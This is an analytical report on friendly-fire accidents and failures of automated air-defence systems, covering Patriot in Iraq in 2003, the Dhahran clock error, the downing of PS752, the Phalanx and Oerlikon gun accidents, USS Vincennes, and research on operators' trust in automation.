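The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one, though 41,000 flights and nine missiles give about 4,600 to one. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the war, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were fratricides.

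Both figures are correct, and they are far apart because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. When the thing a test looks for is very rare, a large share of its alarms will be false even if the test is very accurate. Patriot's operating philosophy assumed a war with 900 enemy missiles and 4,100 friendly sorties. At the same rate of one error per 20,500 sorties, that war would have an expected 0.2 fratricides, or about one in 4,500 engagements. Even with identical equipment, software and crews, trusting the label would be sensible in that war but not in the 2003 war, where nearly one launch in five was at a friendly aircraft.

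It would be hard to improve the equipment enough to make up for how far friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles. In a war with nine missiles and 41,000 sorties, keeping fratricides to 1% of engagements would require Patriot to shoot down a friendly aircraft only once in about 450,000 sorties, a rate 22 times lower than in Iraq. It may be easier to route friendly aircraft away from the batteries, or to require stronger evidence before a launch when few missiles are likely.

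Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A true rate anywhere from about one in 6,000 sorties to one in 170,000 could plausibly have produced them. Many sorties also never came within range of a Patriot battery, so the risk to those that did was higher than one in 20,500.

The 18% also counts only launches, so it leaves out the many false labels that crews rejected. The day after White's death, according to Riggs, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with its coordination centre and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs puts the number of false tracks in the hundreds, and the Arms Control Association reports that Iraq fired at least 23 missiles. If 100 of the false tracks appeared during the fighting, they would have outnumbered the real missiles by more than four to one, even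 if all 23 had shown up on a screen. A crew in that position has good reason to doubt a missile symbol, even if the software identifies almost every aircraft correctly.

### The case for the automatic settings

Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do, and the Board called the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas. The Board judged eight of those engagements successful because other sensors had observed them well enough, and it judged the ninth a probable success. The U.S. Army claimed all nine as successes. None of the attacking ballistic missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces.

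That success depended partly on speed. Iraq's FROG-7 rockets flew such a short distance that a battery had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage them, the Arms Control Association reports. Intelligence officers had also warned of chemical warheads. Commanders did not know that Iraq would fire so few missiles, and a commander who slowed every launch to protect friendly aircraft would have accepted a risk to thousands of soldiers on the ground.

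The test may not have been very demanding. The Board acknowledged that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. It still considered them somewhat difficult targets because they had a short range and had to be hit at high altitude. Patriot also did not fire at at least 14 Iraqi missiles. Four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch, but the Army's report gave no explanation for the other nine. Some of them were probably no threat. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports a Central Command spokeswoman's statement that crews had not fired at six missiles because of where they were going to land. Patriot shot down none of Iraq's cruise missiles, which are harder to track and easier to confuse with aircraft.

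Postol, whose analysis of video footage had undermined the Army's claims for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, said that only the data would settle the 2003 claims. His caution is reasonable, because the Army first claimed 45 intercepts in 1991 and a congressional review found good evidence for four at most. But the 2003 claims have better evidence, since the Board checked them against other sensors and counted conservatively. Patriot's success also does not weaken the Board's criticism, because the same settings that helped it intercept nine missiles gave its crews little chance to notice that two other targets were friendly.

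### More operator control, and what has changed

The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", which would require new software, displays and training. In an unclassified extract from its full report, quoted by Hawley, the Board called for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy and for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army had gone further in its own lessons-learned briefing, recommending that crews operate Patriot manually.

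The F/A-18 case shows that giving operators more control works only if they also have time to check the data behind a label. A person already had to order the launchers out of standby that night, but that person had only a missile label, matching reports and a few seconds. Alpha's officers could use their control because they had time to look at the flight data. Coyle argued that operators could have more control without slowing the launch very much. That seems likely if the display shows a track's speed next to its symbol, and less likely if the crew has to search for it.

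Patriot's next large software upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6, addressed many of the deficiencies that the war had exposed. The Army tested it with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger battalion-level command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. Hawley reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, were "still all-too-frequent" in the operational test. Army evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators for the demands of the upgraded system. Hawley still expected improvements, including training built around active thinking instead of drills.

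Work on the shared air picture has taken longer. The Board expected Patriot to merge by about 2015 with a planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, which would connect closely with other air defences and give each battery three radars with all-round coverage. The Army has since tested a different network, the Integrated Battle Command System. Janes describes a live-fire test in New Mexico in which the network linked two Patriot radars, two Sentinel radars and Patriot launchers. The Army called the test a success, although one interceptor did not launch as planned. A network like this could provide the independent check that Echo lacked, provided that the other radars do not share Patriot's errors.

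A more recent loss of friendly aircraft over Kuwait is weak evidence of whether these changes have worked, because Patriot may not have been involved. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on 1 March, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Kuwait operates Patriot, but TWZ, a defence news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired on the jets. The Journal based its report on three people familiar with the initial accounts.

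## Which accidents did inquiries trace to a fault in the machine or its set-up?

In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile it should have stopped, and investigators traced the failure to a rounding error. This is one of the best candidates for a capability failure in the public record. Others are an Iranian launcher that shot down an airliner in 2020 after its crew had set it up facing the wrong way, and automatic guns that hit friendly forces. In most of these cases, though, the fault caused harm only because somebody had assumed that it would not arise or would not matter.

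### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. Six Patriot batteries were protecting Dhahran's airfields and seaports, but Alpha Battery, which covered the air base, did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to software in the battery's weapons control computer. GAO checked the Army's explanation by examining the assembly-language programs and the machine instructions that caused the error. This is far more direct evidence about a program than anyone has published on the 2003 shootdowns.

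The error affected where the system searched for the missile. After the radar detects something that behaves like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The computer then processes only the radar returns from a zone around that position, called the range gate. The system confirms an object inside the gate as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile and does not fire.

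The prediction needs an accurate time. Patriot's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is a repeating fraction, 0.0001100110011..., as one third is in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short, which made the value about 0.000000095 too small. The calculated time therefore fell behind by 95 billionths of a second for every tenth of a second that the system ran.

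After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths of a second (100 × 3,600 × 10). At 0.0000000954 seconds per tenth, the error had grown to about 0.343 seconds. GAO calculated how far this error would move the range gate, apparently for a target flying at about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours since the last restart | Error in the calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
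|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told the auditors that Patriot could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli data showed a 20% shift after eight hours, or 2.5% an hour, so the gate would reach that limit after about 20 hours. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by at least five times the limit.

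GAO found that the gate drifted further the longer the computer ran, but a slow clock does not fully explain this. If the computer had converted both times in a prediction the same way, their errors would have almost cancelled. Over a one-second interval, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels two millimetres. The two times must therefore have had different errors, but GAO did not explain why.

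Dhahran looks like a clear capability failure. The computer was correctly instructed to look where the Scud would be next, but it could not do so accurately enough. People died because the battery did not fire at a real target, not because it misidentified a friendly aircraft.

The Army had built Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound. A battery would run for only a few hours in one place, then move to avoid detection. After four hours, the clock error would have put the gate about nine metres out for a target at that speed, so the arithmetic was probably accurate enough for the job the designers had in mind. In Saudi Arabia, however, the Army left batteries switched on in permanent positions to stop missiles that flew more than twice as fast.

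The Army also had two weeks' warning. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which US commanders had declined to do because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office in Alabama on 11 February. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users were not running the system for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they never used the Israeli data to do the simple calculation of how long Patriot could run before it stopped working.

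On 21 February the project office told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate. The message did not specify a limit, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. Alpha Battery was then at or near the start of the run that ended in the attack. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the battery offline for less than 20 minutes over four days and kept the gate's shift within 55 metres. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack.

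More precise arithmetic would have fixed the range gate. An order to restart the system every eight hours would also have fixed it, even with the faulty arithmetic still in place. Dhahran was therefore a capability failure that a specification failure left uncorrected. Either remedy would only have given the battery a chance of intercepting the Scud, because Patriot's record against Scuds in that war was poor. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

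### The launcher that shot down Flight PS752

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by US forces. It had positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran to defend against the attack it expected in response. At 06:12, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 (PS752), a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran's international airport. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired two missiles at it from a launcher, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error.

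Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, responded three months later with *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Global Affairs Canada, 2021), in which a forensic team of public servants set out and tested the Iranian account.

In that account, the weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. At 04:54 it moved 100 metres for tactical reasons, and human error left its direction system misaligned by 105 degrees. It stayed on standby until 06:07. At 06:13:56 the operator detected PS752 and classed it as a threat. Twenty-three seconds later the operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds without a reply, the operator fired, although the procedure required the centre's approval.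 The operator fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first.

Some details have changed. An Iranian report from July 2020 gave the misalignment as 107 degrees, according to Binnie (2020) of the defence publisher Janes. The commander of the Guards' aerospace force said the operator had ten seconds to decide, while the official timeline gives 43 seconds from detection to launch. Data from the launcher's recorders might resolve these differences, but Iran had not given Canada access to the recorders.

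A radar measures a target's direction relative to its vehicle, and the computer uses the vehicle's heading to convert that into a compass direction. If the heading is wrong, every compass direction is off by the same angle. PS752 was approaching from the airport to the south-east, but with a misalignment of 105 degrees it would have appeared to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The crew was expecting American missiles that night, and an unknown object would have looked more threatening from there than from almost any other direction.

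The Tor's misalignment was a capability failure in the set-up, because the crew was supposed to align the launcher correctly but unintentionally left its north 105 degrees out. A weapon's settings can also contain a specification failure, but in that case someone intended the value. The US Army, for example, meant the 2003 Patriots' computers to apply their broad missile criteria.

### What the Canadian team disputed

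Global Affairs Canada accepted that the misalignment was likely, but concluded that it should not have caused a shootdown on its own. The misalignment would have rotated the operator's picture, changing the direction a target seemed to come from but not its speed or vertical movement. PS752 was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off. The screen may therefore have shown the operator evidence that the target was not a cruise missile, although the team could not establish how precisely this Tor displayed height.

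The team was not entirely consistent about how much the equipment could have helped. It wrote that a Tor in good condition, used properly, should let an operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, but also that the system cannot easily do this by itself, which is why armies usually link it to a wider command network. If the second statement is right, even a correctly aligned launcher needed outside help to recognise an airliner, and the lost link to command mattered more than the wrong heading.

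IFF may not have helped either. The airliner's transponder was working, but civilian transponders answer queries in one radio band, and the Russian IFF sets known to the team's experts send them in another. The team could not find out whether this launcher had such a set, or whether it was switched on. If the launcher had one, no airliner leaving Tehran could have answered its queries, even with both sets of equipment working. This would have been a worse problem than the British Tornado's broken transponder, because it would have affected every airliner and not just the occasional faulty aircraft.

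The Canadians also doubted the Iranian explanation of how the misalignment arose. A Tor would normally drive 100 metres under its own power, and such systems do not usually need realigning after so short a move. The launcher could have lost its alignment on a longer trailer journey with the power off, and it had reached its site around midnight. The team found nothing to confirm that this was the cause. If the error did date from midnight, the crew and its commanders had six hours to notice it, and nine flights left the airport in that time before PS752. Only four of the nine left after 04:54.

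The claim that the launcher then spent 73 minutes on standby also matters, because if its radar was off, the crew could not have seen the four earlier airliners appear in the wrong part of the sky, and command had almost no chance to catch the mistake. The team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest level of alert would have been on standby. It thought that the launcher was probably operating throughout, that the operator had probably asked command about earlier flights, and that command had "very likely" missed several chances to correct the alignment.

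That conclusion is plausible, but it is an inference from Iran's stated procedures, and the team published no recording of any such exchange. The survival of the four earlier flights fits either version, since the operator may not have seen them or command may have cleared them. If command cleared them, it is hard to see how it failed to notice that the launcher was reporting them in the wrong place.

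The two governments are closer on why the message was lost. Iranian officials raised the possibility that the network was overloaded, and the Canadian team thought this more likely than jamming, for which it found no evidence. It noted, however, that an outage should have affected other launchers too, and that Iran had not reported this. The team also found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval.

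Neither government was neutral, since Iran was investigating its own forces and Canada was preparing to seek reparations. Canada's forensic team also had no access to the crash site, the witnesses or the launcher. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, said that Canada's Transportation Safety Board had accepted an invitation to visit the site, but international rules prevented the Board from passing what it learned in the investigation to the forensic team. The team relied partly on classified information that outsiders cannot check, but its strongest criticisms rest on the Iranian account itself and on how a Tor works.

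### The plan around the launcher

If the launcher had been aligned, the link had worked and the operator had waited for approval, PS752 would very probably have survived. By that test, the shootdown involved capability failures in the set-up, the communications and the crew. But the Iranian authorities had put a launcher on high alert beside an international airport and kept the airport open. An overloaded network and an error in a hurried set-up are both to be expected on such a night.

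Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights out of Tehran as "low", and its only safeguard for them was to require military clearance before each flight started its engines. PS752 got its clearance at 05:55, almost 20 minutes before the first missile. Part of the Iranian military therefore knew that an airliner was about to take off, but Iran has not shown that anyone told the launcher's crew.

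According to the final report, the military repeated its risk assessment after the shootdown, using the actual chain of errors. It again found that PS752 had been safe to fly and that no further measures would have been needed. Since the result did not change, the assessment cannot have been very sensitive to the risk of a shootdown. The errors were probably not independent, because the same state of alert brought the launcher to the airport, filled the network with traffic and put the operator under pressure to fire. This weakens any defence of the assessment on the grounds that so many errors rarely coincide.

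Closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected PS752 regardless of how the launcher was aligned. The Iranian investigators largely did not examine such decisions because they treated the military's actions as outside their scope. Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* describes Canada's efforts since then to close the gaps in the international rules on accident investigation that the Iranian inquiry exposed. On the evidence available, the shootdown involved both capability failures and a specification failure, because the plan was safe only if the launcher, its crew and its communications all worked.

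### Guns that fire automatically

In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 Intruder with its Phalanx gun during an exercise in which the jet was towing a target banner. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, an article on the news site The War Zone, says the crew was to identify the jet overhead, then find the banner and engage it with live ammunition. The banner was made of radar-reflecting material so that the gun would lock on to it more easily. The gun fired on the jet instead, in clear weather, at its maximum rate of 3,000 rounds a minute.

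That account gives no evidence of a capability failure in the Phalanx, which tracked and hit an aircraft as it was designed to do. The faults more likely lay in how the crew selected the target and in the design of the exercise, which put a crewed aircraft in front of a live automatic gun and relied on the banner to draw its fire. These conclusions are tentative because a news article is much weaker evidence than an inquiry's findings.

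Phalanx rounds also reportedly hit the USS Iwo Jima in 1989 and the USS Missouri in 1991. Without an official finding on the cause, neither incident can count as evidence of a specification or capability failure.

### The Oerlikon at Lohatla

The official finding is clearer on the deaths of nine South African soldiers on 12 October 2007. They were training at the army's combat centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape, with the Oerlikon GDF Mk 5, a twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament four days later. He said eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart and facing north, on the first day of the exercise with live ammunition. Technicians had just finished repairing one of them when it fired a burst of explosive shells that killed the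 nine and injured 15 others.

Because the gun was computerised, people soon suspected its software. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch in its subheading. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was looking into the same possibility, although the force's spokesman had said the assumption was that the problem was mechanical. The Register also described an artillery officer who reportedly risked her life trying to stop the gun, which is hard to reconcile with the length of the burst. Both The Register and the minister gave it as an eighth of a second, which is too short for anyone to react, let alone reach the gun.

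Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, announced a police investigation with forensic experts and a separate military board of inquiry. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports that both inquiries attributed the accident to "a mechanical error" and ruled out a software glitch and human negligence. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, an account of the minister's press conference, reports the board's explanation that gun 124 failed where the lever that selects hand or motor drive connects to the traverse, the mechanism that swings the gun from side to side. The guns were in a row, so one that swung a quarter-turn to either side would have pointed along the line at its neighbours.

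This is a capability failure because a part broke, and nobody had programmed or ordered the gun to turn on its own troops. It is only loosely a failure of automation, since the board traced it to a mechanical linkage and not to any component that chose targets.

Outsiders have only the minister's summary. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reports that the opposition Freedom Front Plus accused Lekota of breaking a promise of openness when the completed report stayed secret. According to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, the defence force still considered the matter so sensitive under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, that its chief would brief even her only in person, and only if she asked. The agreement between the police and the military board makes the mechanical explanation more credible, but it does not show whether this lever had failed before or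 what the repair had involved.

### How many pure capability failures remain?

At most one of these accidents, Lohatla, was purely a capability failure. The accidents at Dhahran and Tehran also involved faults, but those faults killed people because commanders had used the weapon in conditions that the design or the plan did not allow for.

This argument can go too far, because anyone can redescribe a broken part as a failure to plan for broken parts, which would leave no capability failures. A fairer standard is whether the people in charge knew of the fault, or could easily have foreseen it in the conditions they had chosen, and whether a practical instruction would have dealt with it. Dhahran clearly meets that standard, because the Army had the Israeli data and the remedy took 90 seconds. PS752 very probably meets it too, since closing the airspace did not require knowing exactly what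 would go wrong with the launcher.

The published evidence on Lohatla does not show that anyone could have foreseen the failure. But technicians had only just repaired the gun, and it was loaded with live ammunition 20 metres from the next crew. If the army's procedures let a repaired gun return to the firing line without an unloaded test of its traverse, one added sentence could have required that test. The board's unpublished report may well cover this.

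## Have crews gone wrong by trusting the machine or by overruling it?

Crews have made both mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner climbing, while several of the crew reported it descending. In 2003 the Patriot crews made the opposite mistake by trusting an incorrect missile symbol. In both cases the decision to fire rested more on a label for the track than on the track's height and speed.

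### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The official account of the 1988 shootdown is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), known as the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. Fogarty had unusually good evidence because the ship's tapes recorded each track second by second, along with the buttons that many operators pressed. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and two senior officers, so they cannot show what those three looked at.

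Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that fighters also used. The missile strike came only seven minutes and eight seconds after radar first detected the plane. The ship's report later that day differed from the tapes on almost every point.

| | Aegis recording at launch | Ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
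| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Type of aircraft | Beyond what Aegis could determine | F-14 fighter |

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first gave the public a similar account. He said the plane was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, diving, and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three statements.

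### The reply from the airport

Any aircraft can answer an IFF query in Mode III, but Mode II is for military aircraft. About three minutes after the Airbus took off, the sailor supervising identification on Vincennes saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the large display. But Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

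The reply had appeared on a separate IFF display. The operator selects, or "hooks", a track on this display, and the equipment accepts replies from within a range gate around it. The gate does not follow the track, so the operator has to keep moving it by hand. The supervisor hooked the Airbus as it left the airport and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft covered some seven nautical miles in that time, at about 300 knots, while the gate stayed near the runway. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. The weather that day trapped radio waves near the surface and could have carried the signal to the ship.

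The IFF equipment worked as its designers intended, but a gate that does not follow the hooked track is a poor design near an airport full of fighters. This was a specification failure, and Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate move with the track. The supervisor also erred by not moving the gate. But the main Aegis record, which ties each reply to a track, held only the civilian code throughout, and anyone who doubted the F-14 label could have found that code there.

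### Where did the descent come from?

The altitude reports to the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the Airbus was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track data to the officers, began to report that the plane was descending. Three others on watch supported this. The inquiry never fully reconciled their testimony with the tapes.

One explanation is stress and expectation. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The crew had reasons to expect a hostile aircraft. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the ship was already in a gunfight. Of the 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf had radioed to aircraft in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian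 military aircraft and only two to airliners.

Fogarty also considered a simpler mistake: the coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for height, or may have mixed up the two numbers on the console. Some of the details fit this well. The coordinator recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, and General George Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the report, described the supposed descent as 1,000 feet per mile. A range in miles, misread as a height in thousands of feet, would fall at that rate.

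*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, blames a change of track number. Ships that share radar data need a common number for each object. Vincennes first called the Airbus 4474, but the computer matched it with track 4131 from the frigate USS Sides and kept that number. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

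Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover problem" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out Cox's account, which depends on the reuse of 4474. The tapes partly support Cox's account. Less than two and a half minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft flying at 448 knots. The ship had reported the target's speed as 445 knots, while the Airbus was flying at 385. But one reading cannot show a descent, and this aircraft was 110 nautical miles away, which should have made the mistake obvious.

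None of these explanations accounts for the 7,800 feet that several witnesses remembered. Fogarty found that the air control supervisor's figure was a real reading from 33 seconds after the missile strike, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. The supervisor had probably remembered it as earlier. Without tapes, an inquiry might have accepted several matching memories as proof of a dive.

Whether this was a specification failure or a capability failure depends on the cause. Reusing a track number within minutes, without making sure that everyone knows, is a specification failure. If the coordinator misread the console, they failed to carry out a correct instruction, which is closer to a human capability failure.

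The displays made either mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers showed a track's position, course and speed, but could not show its height in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its height on a small console display and compare it with an earlier reading. Fogarty recommended adding an option to show height on the large screens. Crowe added that the Navy should look at marking tracks as ascending or descending, and that a commander needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

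### Did the crew overrule Aegis?

Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis data had been his only source of information. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, a report on the leaked findings, put the blame on sailors who had misread the radar data. But Fogarty noted that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft were designed mainly for the open ocean. The Gulf was therefore outside the operating envelope in one important respect, even though every radar reading was accurate.

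*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, claiming that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. Crowe's review contradicts this, saying that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. One operator labelled the track "unknown-assumed enemy", and others changed that to F-14. The crew overlooked measurements that fitted an airliner, but it did not overrule an identification made by Aegis.

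Trust in Aegis also played a part aboard USS Sides, which was about 18 miles from Vincennes and had less advanced equipment. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting no radar signals typical of an F-14, and judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had better information.

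The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed on whether the crew's errors changed the outcome. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought neither the IFF error nor the altitude error was critical, because an attacker can fly in an airline corridor, send a civilian code, and strike from 13,000 feet. Each of Crowe's points is fair, but together they imply that almost nothing Aegis could measure would have shown that the Airbus was harmless. If Crowe is right, any airliner that flew towards a US ship during a gun battle and did not answer the radio was in danger, however well the crew read its screens. The main problem would then be the rules and the airspace arrangements. Fogarty had more confidence in the data, and called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

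### The international inquiry and the Navy's critics

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sent five experts of its own. UPI (1988) reported that they confirmed the American claim that warnings had been sent, but found that the airliner's crew may not have been monitoring the frequency on which the ship sent four of the warnings. ICAO (1989) found the flight crew properly qualified and gave no indication that they were unfit to fly.

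Even a pilot who heard the warnings might not have realised they were meant for his aircraft. The Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988* notes that the Airbus could not receive the military distress frequency, and that it is uncertain whether the crew could have quickly identified their flight as the one the ship was challenging. Fogarty also found the wording ambiguous. The warnings gave an aircraft's course and speed, but not its transponder code. Vincennes was receiving code 6760, which the pilots knew was theirs, so reading it out would have told them the warnings were for them. Fogarty recommended doing so in future.

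Iran asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States and recognise an international crime. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) records that the council instead deplored an accident that followed from "events and errors in identification of the aircraft". The council also asked states to coordinate civil and military activity better. It emphasised the airspace more than Fogarty did, though he also wanted new air routes over the Gulf.

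Critics of the Navy's version focus on what happened before the seven minutes. Cox writes that Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders, after a gunboat fired a short burst near its helicopter. The Navy removed this from the public version of the report, and Crowe at first wrongly said that the ship had been in international waters. Rogers already had a reputation for aggressive ship handling, and earlier that morning had taken the ship off its assigned station until a superior ordered it back. Other commanders at the scene thought Rogers had created the emergency.

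That criticism is serious because the official defence of Rogers rests on how little time he had. An inquiry that examines only what happened after the airliner took off will find that he was under extreme pressure. If it also examines the hour before, it may ask why an air-defence cruiser was chasing small boats beneath an airline route.

### What the Army's researchers found about Patriot crews

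Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study of Patriot, had complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The Army's boards of inquiry had already produced step-by-step accounts of the shootdowns. Vane instead wanted to know how air defenders had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley and other researchers read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train.

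Their explanation starts long before the war. Designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's known misclassification of tracks, but never tested this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines. A board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

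This was a case study with no comparison group, and it drew on classified Army findings that outsiders cannot check. Human-factors specialists are also likely to find human-factors causes, but the Defense Science Board's separate review also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

Reliable automation gives people little reason to keep checking it. Suppose the software mislabels one track in 1,000, and an operator checks 20 tracks per shift. The operator will find an error about once in 50 shifts. After dozens of shifts without finding one, most people will check less carefully, and they will have had almost no practice at recognising errors. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

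Training can make this worse. If every missile symbol in a drill is a real missile and the crew scores well by firing quickly, checking only lowers its score. Such a crew still has the authority to reject the computer's label, but it hasn't practiced doing so and doesn't know when the software tends to fail. An operator who approves 98 of every 100 wrong labels formally makes each decision but reduces wrongful launches by only 2%.

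*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the problems of supervising automated air defences. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), by the same researchers, recommends training that builds an understanding of how the system works rather than fixed habits.

The Army could have learned some of this from the Navy. Hawley's review of two decades of human-factors work on Patriot found no mention of the USS Vincennes accident, although specialists had discussed it widely. Evaluators had seen early signs of the problems that appeared in 2003, but they often attributed them to training gaps that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

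### What experiments show

In the most relevant recent experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

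In the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0–21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

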